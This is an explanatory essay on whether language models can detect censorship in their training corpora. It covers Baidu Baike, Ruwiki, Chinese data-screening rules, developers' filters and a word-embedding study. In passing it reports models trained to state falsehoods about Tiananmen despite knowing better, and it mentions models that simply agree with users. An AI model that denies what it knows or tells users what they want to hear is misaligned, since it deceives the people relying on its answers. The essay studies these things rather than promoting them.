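# Can a Language Model Recognize That Its Training Data Was Censored?

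## What it would mean for a model to recognize censorship in its training data

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Nearly everything it can state about the world comes from its corpus, the text its developers trained it on, which they gather mostly from the internet. Governments, publishers and the developers themselves have cut, slanted or scripted some of that text. Could a model trained on it notice, without outside help, that something is missing or false? Hardly any experiments have tested the whole question. Researchers have tested parts of it, often while studying something else, so it helps to define what would count as an answer.

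The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. First they collect and clean the text. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns a broad range of information from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or reward the outputs people prefer and penalize the rest. This later stage mostly determines what a model refuses to discuss. A word embedding is a much simpler product of a corpus. It is a list of numbers that represents a word, and a program learns it from the words that appear around that word.

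### How text goes missing

Censors can remove text after it is published or block it beforehand. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, used an experiment to distinguish the two. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites, submitted their own posts, and checked from computers around the world which ones appeared. They also set up their own site and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. Some posts appeared immediately, and a human censor might then read them within about 24 hours and remove them. Others were held in a queue, usually because software had matched a keyword, until a censor decided whether to publish them. Two-thirds of the sites used this kind of automated review.

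What a corpus can contain depends on whether censors remove a post after publication or stop it in review. A post that stayed up for some hours may survive in copies and replies, and the sites showed that a censor had removed it, but a post stopped in review leaves nothing on the public web. King and colleagues noted this problem in earlier research, which collected posts from the web and so could observe only those that had passed review. A program that gathers web text for a language model has the same limitation.

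Their results also show that in 2014 the censors removed posts about protests and other collective action, even posts that supported the government, but left up harsh criticism of leaders. To recognize this censorship, a model would have needed to look for missing discussion of collective action rather than missing criticism.

Self-censorship acts even earlier, because the author never writes the text. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, attribute it to intimidation and to laws. The Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike, for instance, makes editors register their real names. Blocking a website also reduces how much is written for it, because people contribute less to a site that has lost its readers, and in both cases the unwritten articles can't be counted.

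A government can also fill the news with its own text. In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025), Hannah Waight and three colleagues documented how the Chinese government makes newspapers print articles it has written. *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief on the study from the Stanford research center SCCEI, reports that these scripted articles rose from 6.7% of front-page articles in Communist Party newspapers in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021. The researchers found them by looking for near-identical articles in ten or more of 46 newspapers on the same day, and checked the method against leaked directives. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a larger group that includes the same four researchers, uses the term "state-coordinated media" for news that a state scripts or selects, whoever prints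 it. The paper treats flooding a corpus with the state's text and removing its critics' text as twin powers.

Developers make the last cut when they filter the training data to remove duplicates, pornography, private data and, in some cases, dangerous knowledge. Their tools are often crude. In *Position*, a paper on how censors can reuse safety methods, Ball and Hackemann (2026) mention filters that count "dirty words", as well as trained classifiers that can pick out more abstract content. Developers usually filter for safety or quality, but the same tools work just as well for censorship. Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese companies filter their training text with lists of politically forbidden keywords.

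Corpus censorship is the systematic removal, prevention or replacement of text before anyone trains a model on it. Ordinary filtering by developers can leave the same kind of gap for a different reason, so a model that noticed a gap would still have to work out whether censorship or filtering caused it.

### Two models, one answer

Suppose a dam failed above the invented town of Orlec in August 1987 and drowned three hundred people. The government had ignored its engineers' warnings. It ordered the newspapers to report only that the authorities had drained the reservoir for repairs. Decades later, two developers each train a language model. Model A's corpus contains the official report, many reprints of it, and no other account. Model B's corpus also contains survivors' memoirs and foreign news stories, but in post-training its developer rewarded it for giving the official version.

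Someone asks both models, "What happened at the Orlec dam in August 1987?" Both answer that the authorities drained the reservoir for repairs.

Model A is a case of corpus censorship. Its answer hides nothing and fairly summarizes everything it learned, so questioning cannot make it recall the deaths. Ball and Hackemann state the general rule that a model cannot generate information absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. This rule seems right about recall, but it leaves open whether a model could *infer* the deaths from facts that the censors overlooked, such as a sudden drop in Orlec's population or a new cemetery.

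Model B is a case of trained suppression, meaning post-training that makes a model withhold or deny something it learned in pretraining. The model learned from the memoirs, and post-training added the denial. Ball and Hackemann describe post-training changes as shallower than changes to the pretraining text, and further training or adversarial prompts can undo them. The Chinese Qwen3 models behave this way. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that these models often state falsehoods about the 1989 Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. Regulation pushes developers toward such training. China's internet regulator reportedly asks them to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the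 Party.

A single answer rarely shows which case applies. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared how 14 models described political figures. It calls refusals hard censorship and silent omissions soft censorship, and it counts an omission when a model leaves out a point that most of the others mentioned. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that they often cannot judge the intent behind an omission, and that censored training text can produce the same behavior indirectly. An outright refusal, though, suggests post-training or a filter added to the finished product. Telling the two cases apart more firmly takes special tests, and many real models are probably a mixture of A and B.

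Because of this distinction, recognizing censorship would mean something different for each model. Model B would have to report that it has learned an account it does not give in its answers. Model A has no such account, so it could only detect that its training text looks wrong.

### Four levels of recognition

"Recognizing censorship" can mean several achievements, some much harder than others. The table lists four, using Model A and the same question about Orlec. A model's "belief" here is a claim it makes consistently across different wordings of a question.

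| Level | What the model does | Answer to "What happened at the Orlec dam in August 1987?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowing that censorship exists | States, when asked about the press, that this government censored it | "The authorities drained the reservoir for repairs." |
| 2. Detecting a gap | Notices that it has less on the topic than it should | "The authorities drained the reservoir for repairs, though I have oddly little about Orlec that month." |
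| 3. Attributing the gap to deliberate removal | Prefers censorship to chance or obscurity as the explanation | "The official report mentions repairs. The local press covered repairs at other dams in detail, so someone probably suppressed the coverage here." |
| 4. Correcting the belief | Changes its view of the event | "The official report mentions repairs, but the dam probably failed and people probably died." |

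Level 1 requires only correct answers to general questions about the press, and current models can give many of them. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) asked six models 117 questions from the World Press Freedom survey about each of 180 countries. The models agreed most closely about the countries where the press is least free, and they rated most countries below the expert scores. But the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, rated China more favorably than their other ratings would predict, and DeepSeek put it nearly 20 points above the experts on a 100-point scale. Loaiza and colleagues suspect that authoritarian governments suppress critical reporting about their own press, so models never learn from it. If so, the most effective censorship reduces models' ability to meet even level 1. But the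 study did not test this, and Google's Gemini favored the United States by a similar margin, which suppressed reporting can hardly explain.

A model can reach level 1 merely by repeating its training data. A corpus that includes foreign newspapers contains thousands of statements that China censors its media, and a model can reproduce them as it reproduces the boiling point of water. A model's statements about itself can also be repetition. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini to write a poem and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. They conclude that it was imitating the way human writers talk about their work. The statement "My training data may contain censored material" could be the same kind of imitation, even though it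 is true.

A true report of censorship is therefore not enough to show recognition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) also requires grounding, which means that a model's description of its internal state must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is correct, but it may say so only because it was trained to. Lindsey tests grounding by inserting the activity pattern for a concept into a running model and checking whether the model reports it. The matching test for censorship is to train a model on the full record of Orlec. If that model gives the same warning about missing information, in the same words, the warning does not depend on whether the record was censored.

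Lindsey also requires that the model not work out its state by reading its own output. Comșa and Shanahan count it as introspection when a model correctly infers one of its own settings from text it has just written. This looser standard seems better for the present question, because a model that wrote out everything it had on Orlec, noticed how little there was and suspected censorship would have recognized something real about its training data.

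Level 1 knowledge can also sit beside a censored belief for years of use without touching it. To doubt the Orlec story, a model has to combine "this government hid disasters from the press" with "my account of Orlec comes from that press". Models are surprisingly poor at such combinations when they have to answer at once:

- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small models from scratch on artificial facts. The models learned every single fact. They could chain two of them when the second had already served as a second step in training, and stayed near chance when they had met it only on its own.
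- In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models gave a person's birth year correctly at least 99% of the time. When they had to reach the year through another person born in the same year, most did little better than guessing, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%.
- *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models answered both halves of a question and still missed the whole in up to 18% of cases.

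These are limits on silent reasoning, and the first two experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. A model that writes its steps down can split the problem into two easy questions. The harder obstacle is that the model may not have learned which newspaper a claim came from, because pretraining teaches it to predict text and doesn't require it to retain the source. It may have learned that state newspapers lie, but not that its information about Orlec came from one. Waight and colleagues make a related point when they write that state influence on training data "severs information and opinion from their source".

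Evidence for level 2 has to show that a model reacts to the removal of text and not just to sparse coverage. Every corpus has little text on most subjects, so a model that expresses doubt about all obscure events will express doubt about the censored ones even if it can't detect censorship. The cleanest design would train two models on the same corpus, with reports of certain events removed from one copy, and ask both about those events and about equally obscure ones whose coverage was left intact. Censorship is harder to recognize when scripted text replaces the removed reports, though there may be little of it. SCCEI reports that until about January 20, 2020, some 700 Chinese newspapers together printed fewer than 50 articles a day on COVID-19, nearly all of them scripted. After the Wuhan lockdown they printed 10,000 to 15,000 a day.

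A model could notice that early silence and still misread it, since newspapers also print little about a disease that few people have heard of. Level 3 requires evidence that the model can tell these explanations apart. An experimenter might remove equal amounts of text in three ways (at random, with an ordinary quality filter, and by a censor's rule) and test whether the model suspects censorship only in the third case. Outside clues also help. For example, SCCEI's brief notes that Chinese internet searches about the disease were rising while independent reporting lagged, which is hard to explain by simple ignorance.

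Level 4 requires the model's answer to move toward the truth without the model discounting everything official. Scripted text is often accurate. One scripted article in the Chinese newspaper study, for example, was a factual-sounding report on heavy rain in May 2012. A fair test therefore mixes false official accounts with true ones and counts mistakes in both directions. It also matters whether the model or the questioner raised the suspicion. The question "Did the government cover up a disaster at Orlec?" already supplies most of what levels 3 and 4 require, and a model that tends to agree with users will say yes even if the dam really was under repair.

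A model need not reach these levels in order. A model trained on a lot of material about dams might guess that one had failed without recognizing that anything was censored. And if Model B, when pressed, finally states that three hundred people drowned, it has not reached a higher level, because the deaths were in its corpus from the start.

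## State-controlled encyclopedias and filtered corpora

Model A could not recall the Orlec disaster because censors had shaped the text before its developer collected it. Encyclopedias are the clearest example of this in real training text. Developers have long trained language models on Wikipedia, which is large and free to copy, and organizations in China and Russia have built substitutes that follow national law. These substitutes cover many of the same subjects as Wikipedia, so researchers can compare the versions to see what the controls changed.

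### Baidu Baike's rules

Baidu, which runs China's dominant search engine, launched the encyclopedia Baidu Baike in April 2006. Volunteers write the articles, as on Wikipedia, but Liao (2015) found in *Harnessing the Power of Collaborative Filtering* that salaried employees review most edits before they appear, and that users can't see the review. Edits to Chinese Wikipedia appear at once, and other volunteers may then undo them in public. About 100 elite Baidu Baike volunteers have a "green channel" that normally lets them skip the review. Baidu's staff choose these volunteers, appraise their work and send them gifts.

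The site's rules list seven categories of content to delete. One is "reactionary content", which covers malicious criticism of the state system, malicious attacks on officials, and links to such material. Liao also cites documents allegedly leaked from Baidu, including employee logs and government directives, that describe daily monitoring with keyword software.

The sourcing rule probably matters most for a language model. Yang and Roberts report that on pages about national leaders, political figures, political information and the military, editors may cite only government outlets such as the news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily*. An article written under this rule can be long, well referenced and mostly accurate, but it contains no sign of the sources its editors had to leave out. Because the site requires real names, anyone who tries to get around the rule does so under their own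 name.

Yang and Roberts list several subjects that have an article in Chinese Wikipedia but none in Baidu Baike, including the "June 4th Incident" (the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests) and the activists Chen Guangcheng and Wu'erkaixi. When they tried to create entries titled "June Fourth Movement" and "Wu'erkaixi", the site automatically returned an error. This is much better evidence of censorship than a missing page, which may be missing only because nobody wrote it. But the test works one title at a time, and Yang and Roberts concede that without Baidu's internal list, nobody can know how many of the missing pages are due to censorship.

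A technical choice also slanted Baidu Baike, without anyone deleting text, by limiting who could write for it. The encyclopedia launched with a character encoding that handles only the simplified characters of mainland China, which shut out people who write in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Baidu already supported the international encoding in its Japanese services, so Liao doubts that it lacked the ability to do so for Baidu Baike. In 2012, all 77 of Baidu Baike's elite volunteers who disclosed where they lived were in mainland China, while 33 of the 72 Chinese Wikipedia administrators who did so lived in Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan or Singapore.

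### What blocking Wikipedia did

The Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia on and off for years and has blocked all of it since May 2015. Yang and Roberts cite an estimate that the 2015 block reduced the site's page views by about 3 million a day. They also cite Zhang and Zhu, who studied a 2005 block and found that contributions fell even among users outside the mainland, who could still edit.

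By September 2012 Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia, had more than 5.3 million entries, while Chinese Wikipedia had about 527,000. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia.

China's block on Wikipedia only partly explains Baidu Baike's dominance. Baidu Baike overtook Chinese Wikipedia about three days after its launch, partly by copying Wikipedia's articles, some of which still contained the phrase "citation needed". *Who's the Boss?*, a 2013 comparison by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, attributes more of Baidu Baike's success to Baidu's position in the search market. But mainland readers could not easily reach Wikipedia when Baidu Baike appeared, and it seems unlikely that a copy would have displaced an accessible original so completely.

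The copying makes it less reliable to check one encyclopedia against the other. If both give the same account of a chemical reaction or a Tang dynasty poet, one may have copied it from the other, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The two are more independent on political subjects, where Baidu's reviewers intervened.

Baidu Baike's size made it attractive as training text. By 2021 researchers building Chinese language software were increasingly using it, and word embeddings trained on it did better on some tasks than those trained on other corpora. Its articles can now reach corpora in other languages too, because in January 2026 Baidu launched BaiduWiki, which offers them in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese, translated with the help of AI.

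### Why Citizen Lab could not prove removal

Citizen Lab looked for censorship in Baidu Baike and a Chinese competitor, Hudong, by using Chinese Wikipedia as a reference corpus, a comparable body of text that the same censors don't control. Its program searched each site for articles matching 5,143 terms, some popular and some known to be politically sensitive. It found matches for 3,600 terms on Baidu Baike and 3,539 on Hudong.

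That leaves about 30% of the terms without a direct match. This figure doesn't measure censorship, because the program relied on titles and could miss an article that existed under a different name. Chinese Wikipedia is also an imperfect reference, because many of its editors live in Taiwan and write about what interests people there.

Short articles were just as ambiguous as evidence of censorship. Wikipedia's article on the dissident artist Ai Weiwei had more than 20,000 characters and Baidu Baike's had 2,000, even though Baidu Baike's articles in the sample were longer on average (12,679 characters against 8,174). The gap could be a sign of censorship, but it could also mean that fewer people in mainland China were interested in Ai. Locked articles, which ordinary users can't edit, were no more reliable as evidence, because Wikipedia locks pages to stop vandalism. Its list of locked pages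 included Goldbach's conjecture and Galápagos tortoises.

Even when someone had clearly kept a subject out, the researchers could not tell who. The government might have ordered the omission, the company might have guessed what the government wanted, or users might have censored themselves.

The most direct evidence came from error messages. When a user tried to edit certain locked pages, Hudong replied that the user was not allowed to edit "sensitive entries". The message confirms that the site treated the subject as sensitive, but it appears only when someone tries to edit, so a program that collects articles for a corpus would never retrieve it.

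Citizen Lab's researchers knew Chinese politics well and had three encyclopedias to compare, but they still could not reliably tell whether the gaps they found were caused by censorship. A model trained only on Baidu Baike would have much less information to judge from.

### Ruwiki

Researchers could be far more precise about Ruwiki because it began as a copy of Russian Wikipedia. Vladimir Medeyko, who had headed the Russian association that supported Wikipedia, launched it in June 2023 as a fork, a copy that its new owners edit separately. Its editors removed or rewrote whatever conflicted with Russian law. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reports that they regularly remove criticism of the government, references to people the state has labeled "foreign agents", and reports of torture in prisons.

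*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,925,452 pages on Ruwiki, the fork, with Russian Wikipedia, using data from May to September 2023. Every saved version of a wiki page has an identification number. If the number of a Ruwiki page's latest version also appeared in Wikipedia's history, the page was an exact copy. If it did not, Ruwiki's editors had changed the page, and the researchers isolated the changes by comparing the latest version with the last one the two sites shared.

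They found that 97.33% of the pages were plain copies. Another 0.92% (17,745 pages) were unavailable because someone had deleted them or restricted access. Ruwiki's editors had changed the remaining 1.75% (33,664 pages), but only a little over half of these had changes to the text itself. The others differed in formatting, references, labels or images.

The changed pages were popular, drawing 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, and pages with altered text drew 9.6%. Page views measure what readers would encounter rather than what a model would learn, because developers who train on an encyclopedia normally include every article regardless of its traffic. But the figures do suggest that people will ask a model about these subjects unusually often.

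Trokhymovych and colleagues sorted the changes by having a language model summarize each one and then grouping similar summaries. After they corrected the groups, about 92% of the summaries fitted their category.

| Kind of change | Share of classified pages |
|---|---|
| Moving occupied Ukrainian territory to Russia | 24.2% |
| Updating templates, references and geographical labels | 18.2% |
| Adding cultural labels and age warnings | 11.8% |
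| Changing the vocabulary of the war, such as removing "invasion" | 11.2% |
| Removing notices that told editors to take care | 10.4% |
| Cutting or softening statements about sanctions | 8.2% |
| Adding Russian legal information to pages on medicines | 5.3% |
| Changes on LGBT subjects | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

The three categories that concern the war in Ukraine add up to about 44%. Much of the rest is routine maintenance, so the 1.75% overstates how many pages the editors slanted. But they changed a large share of the pages on sensitive subjects, including 77.5% of those that concerned both Ukraine and Russia.

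This pattern would make the slant hard for a model trained on Ruwiki to notice. The model would learn ordinary chemistry, geography and music history from articles almost all copied from Wikipedia, and these would agree with the rest of its corpus. That agreement would not be evidence that the pages on the war are reliable.

Some obvious tests for censorship also fail on the altered pages. *A useless add-on* (2025), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, notes that Ruwiki describes the war as an indirect military confrontation between Russia and the US and NATO, and calls the 2020 poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny "supposed". Yet Ruwiki's article on Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation lists all 29 investigative films the group released between 2015 and 2023, while Russian Wikipedia's mentions six. A program that treated less detail as a sign of censorship would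 flag Russian Wikipedia here instead of Ruwiki.

### The plan to train models on Ruwiki

In 2023 Medeyko announced a plan to train large language models on Ruwiki's text, but the public product that followed was an AI search feature. Since October 2024, Ruwiki's search function has used YandexGPT, a model from the Russian technology company Yandex, to write answers based on Ruwiki's articles, with links to them. Some accounts say the model was trained on Ruwiki, but the developers' description fits a system that looks up articles when a user asks a question and passes them to a model trained on other text. In such a system, Ruwiki would control the answers through its articles even though they were not in the model's training data.

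*Using Encyclopedic Texts for Training and Inference of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), an article in a Russian computing journal, discusses using Wikipedia and Ruwiki to train models and during inference. *RuWikiBench* (Grigor'ev and Chernyshev, 2025) uses Ruwiki to test how well models write encyclopedia articles. The partnership with Yandex continues, according to *Вопрос достоверности данных становится критическим*, an August 2026 Kommersant interview in which Medeyko also discussed the site's growth to 13 million users. A plan to train a model on Ruwiki has been announced, but no such training has been documented.

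When Meduza had tested Yandex's model a year earlier, it had responded to awkward political questions by asking the user to change the subject. Once it could search Ruwiki's approved articles, it answered them, though vaguely. A supply of censored text reduces the need for refusals, which are a visible sign of control. But the model still explained how to get around Russia's website blocks, apparently because Ruwiki's editors had missed some of its more than two million entries.

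Ruwiki has not repeated Baidu Baike's success. Kolomychenko writes in *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as "Undesirable"?* (2026) that the Kremlin has failed to develop a viable domestic alternative to Wikipedia. But a site with few readers can still influence a language model, because web crawlers can collect its text. ZN.ua's *Фейкові ЗМІ і клони Вікіпедії*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2026 Bloomberg report, describes leaked documents from the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency. The documents outline a network of pseudo-encyclopedias, fake news outlets and supposed research centers intended to influence search engines and AI chatbots.

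### What China requires of a corpus

China also regulates training data directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. They require developers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and personal information, and take steps to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

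In February 2024, a technical document from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, set out a procedure for screening training data. Before collecting text from a source, a developer should check a sample of it and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy" information. After collection, the developer should check the text again, then use keyword lists, classifiers and human spot checks to catch what remains. The forbidden category includes pornography and incitement to violence, but also text that incites subversion of state power or damages the national image. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the document in November 2025 and kept the same general approach.

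The 5% rule removes much more than the forbidden text. Suppose 6% of the articles on a foreign newspaper's website contain forbidden text. A developer who follows the rule drops the whole site, including its football results and flood reports. A model trained on the remaining text would have gaps in subjects that censors don't care about. The rule also favors already censored sources, since these pass the check easily.

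### Developers' filters

Developers elsewhere also remove text by rule. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to see how. The methods include word lists, classifiers that recognize toxic text, and quality filters, which keep only pages that resemble a source the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mention no filter for harmful content, so outsiders cannot tell whether the developers used one.

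They then tested seven filters on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They took five samples of about 103,000 pages each, identified some 128,000 mentions of real people in each sample, and measured how many each filter removed. A list of mostly sexual words removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. The three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% for every group, though they also tended to remove more mentions of women than of men.

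The quality filters removed far more mentions than the filters that target offensive language, and they affected men more than women. A filter that favors pages similar to those recommended by Reddit users cut 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasize the harm to women, which holds for most of the offensive-language filters, but the largest losses in their data come from a filter that nobody designed with gender or offense in mind. If a model detected thin coverage of a subject, an ordinary quality filter would often be a more likely explanation than a censor.

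A second audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran four filters on Common Crawl text and collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of them had flagged. Among these, the sexual word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences. Every sentence in the set had already triggered some filter, which inflates these percentages. They compare the filters with one another and do not measure what share of all writing about transgender people or Central Americans a corpus loses.

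Two students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The exact figure is unreliable because there were only two judges, they agreed moderately, and the sample was chosen to include many disputed cases. Still, much of what the filters remove is probably harmless, such as a film review that mentions a drag queen. A word list, like a censor's keyword list, matches the vocabulary of a subject, so it also removes some of the sober writing about it.

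### What an outsider can compare

Ruwiki left the best record of its changes, mostly by accident. Its owners copied Wikipedia's page histories along with the articles, so each altered page pointed back to the version it came from. Researchers can trace changes this way only while the site keeps its histories usable, and in April 2024 users found that the function for comparing any two versions of an article had disappeared. Because Trokhymovych and colleagues started from Wikipedia's list of titles, their method also misses articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch.

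The makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, released it both with and without its filter, so anyone can list what the filter removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers no longer disclose this much. The Chinese standard expects developers to keep records of the text they collect themselves, but does not expect them to publish these records.

Baidu Baike leaves much less evidence of censorship. It never publishes the edits its reviewers reject, and when an article is missing, the only comparison is Wikipedia's version. China's block of Wikipedia weakens that comparison, because it discouraged people from writing the articles that would have exposed the gaps. Wikipedia, by contrast, keeps a public history of its edits and disputes. In 2005 and 2007, some editors of the Chinese edition proposed censoring it so that the government would unblock it, and anyone can still read the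 arguments that led the community to refuse.

A model trained on these sites would normally get none of this evidence, because the version numbers, error messages and unfiltered copies sit outside the article text that developers collect. A corpus with both Ruwiki and Russian Wikipedia would at least contain two conflicting accounts of the war. But the two sites' pages often differ by only a few sentences, so tools that remove near-duplicates might delete one version before training.

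## Word embeddings trained on censored and open encyclopedias

Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia describe Chinese politics differently, and a program trained on either one may learn its slant. Yang and Roberts tested this in 2021 by comparing word embeddings that the same algorithm had produced from each encyclopedia. Their study tests whether a censored corpus leaves a measurable slant in what a program learns, but not whether the program can recognize the censorship, because word embeddings cannot assess the text they were trained on.

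In 2021, developers commonly downloaded ready-made word embeddings and built other software with them, such as programs that sort news. Any slant in the embeddings could pass into that software without its developers seeing the original training text. Large language models have since replaced embeddings for most purposes.

### How a program learns the vectors

Yang and Roberts used embeddings released with *Analogical Reasoning on Chinese Morphological and Semantic Relations* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2018). The algorithm, word2vec, starts by giving every word a vector, here a list of 300 random numbers. It then moves through the corpus, adjusting the numbers so that each word becomes better at predicting its neighbors (up to five words on each side) and worse at predicting five words drawn at random. After five passes through the text, words that appear in similar surroundings have similar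 vectors, so "purse" is close to "handbag" and far from "airplane".

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors p and q:

cos(p, q) = (p · q) / (|p| |q|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the cosine depend only on their directions. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

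To measure whether a word has good or bad associations, researchers take its average cosine with a set of positive words and subtract its average cosine with a set of negative words. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with "stability" at (1, 0) and "chaos" at (0, 1). If "democracy" lies 20 degrees from "stability" and 70 degrees from "chaos" in one corpus, the cosines are 0.94 and 0.34, and its score is 0.60. If it lies 65 degrees from "stability" and 25 degrees from "chaos" in another corpus, the cosines are 0.42 and 0.91, and its score is −0.48 (calculated before rounding).

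This kind of test comes from Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They compared two groups of words within one embedding and found, for example, that flower names were closer than insect names to pleasant words. They acknowledge that distances between vectors have no intuitive meaning, but they could interpret theirs because psychologists had already measured the same associations in people. Nobody had a similar benchmark for how close "democracy" should be to "chaos", so Yang and Roberts compared the same words across two embeddings.

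### The comparison

The researchers chose ten categories in advance. Five covered ideas and people that the Chinese Communist Party discourages or denounces: freedom, democracy, elections, collective action, and "negative figures" such as dissidents. They expected these to be closer to negative words in Baidu Baike's vectors than in Wikipedia's. They expected the reverse for the other five, which were social control, surveillance, the Party itself, historical events, and "positive figures", meaning Party leaders.

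For most categories, three Chinese speakers agreed on one representative word, such as "election". The researchers then listed the 50 words closest to it in each encyclopedia's embedding and kept synonyms and narrower terms, but dropped words that were too specific, such as "Japanese Diet". Using both embeddings reduced the risk of a list that suited only one of them. For historical events and negative figures, they used names instead.

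They used two sets of positive and negative words. One was a short list based on the Party's propaganda, which presents China as stable and prosperous and Western democracies as chaotic and declining. The other was a general dictionary of favorable and unfavorable Chinese words, not specific to politics.

Two embeddings are not directly comparable, because each training run centers its words on a different point, which distorts the angles between them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart, but shifting both by ten units in each dimension gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are only about 5 degrees apart. Yang and Roberts corrected for this by subtracting the mean from each of the 300 dimensions and dividing by the standard deviation. They also kept only words that had vectors in both embeddings, which removed six of their target words.

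They then calculated an effect size for each category, which is the difference between the two embeddings' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They randomly reassigned word vectors between the two embeddings many times to see how easily chance could produce each difference. Finally, they repeated the comparison using the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, in place of Baidu Baike.

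In the table, a negative number means the controlled text was less favorable than Wikipedia. A † marks results that were not statistically significant in the expected direction (p > 0.05).

| Category | Expected sign | Baidu Baike, propaganda words | Baidu Baike, dictionary | *People's Daily*, propaganda words | *People's Daily*, dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | − | −0.62 | 0.06† | −0.29† | −0.51 |
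| Democracy | − | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.40† | −0.97 |
| Elections | − | −0.27† | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Collective action | − | −0.66 | −0.09† | −0.81 | −0.10† |
| Negative figures | − | −0.91 | 0.50† | 0.44† | −0.06† |
| Social control | + | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Surveillance | + | 0.09† | 0.73 | 0.31† | 0.84 |
| Communist Party | + | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Historical events | + | 0.14† | 0.27 | 0.29† | 0.22 |
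| Positive figures | + | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.51 | 1.29 |

Baidu Baike differed in the expected direction in all ten categories with the propaganda words and in eight with the dictionary. Seven of these differences were significant with each word list. The results are clearest for the Party and its leaders, whose names are much closer to favorable words in both controlled corpora.

In embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, words for freedom and collective action are closer to words for turmoil and decline than they are in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, but hardly any closer to unfavorable words in general. The propaganda narrative would produce roughly this pattern, since it presents political freedom as destabilizing rather than simply bad.

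The results for negative figures did not fit the expected pattern. Baidu Baike's vectors placed these figures closer to the negative propaganda words than Wikipedia's did, as expected, but also closer to the dictionary's *favorable* words, by 0.50. That second difference would have been significant in a test for an effect in that direction. Yang and Roberts suggest that censorship left too little text about these people for their vectors to form strong associations. Of the 18 figures whose links they counted, two-thirds had more links in Wikipedia, despite its having far fewer articles. The results were erratic, which a lack of text would explain better than it would explain results near zero. The category also mixes dissidents such as Liu Xiaobo, whom censors try to keep out of sight, with members of the Gang of Four, whom the Party openly blames for the Cultural Revolution.

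### A test on news headlines

Yang and Roberts next tested whether the slant would affect software built on the embeddings. They had people label a random sample of about 5,000 Chinese headlines on all subjects as positive, negative or neutral. They then trained three kinds of classifier to predict the labels: naive Bayes, a support vector machine and a small neural network. Each classifier was given only the average of the vectors for a headline's words. They trained one version of each with Baidu Baike's vectors and another with Wikipedia's, using the same headlines and labels so that only the embeddings differed.

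The test used 12,628 Google News headlines that contained the target words. The main analysis left out neutral headlines, which were harder to classify. Overall accuracy was almost the same with either encyclopedia's vectors. The neural network was 82.8% accurate with Baidu Baike's and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, and the other two classifiers also did slightly better with Baidu Baike's. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had a small reason to choose the censored source.

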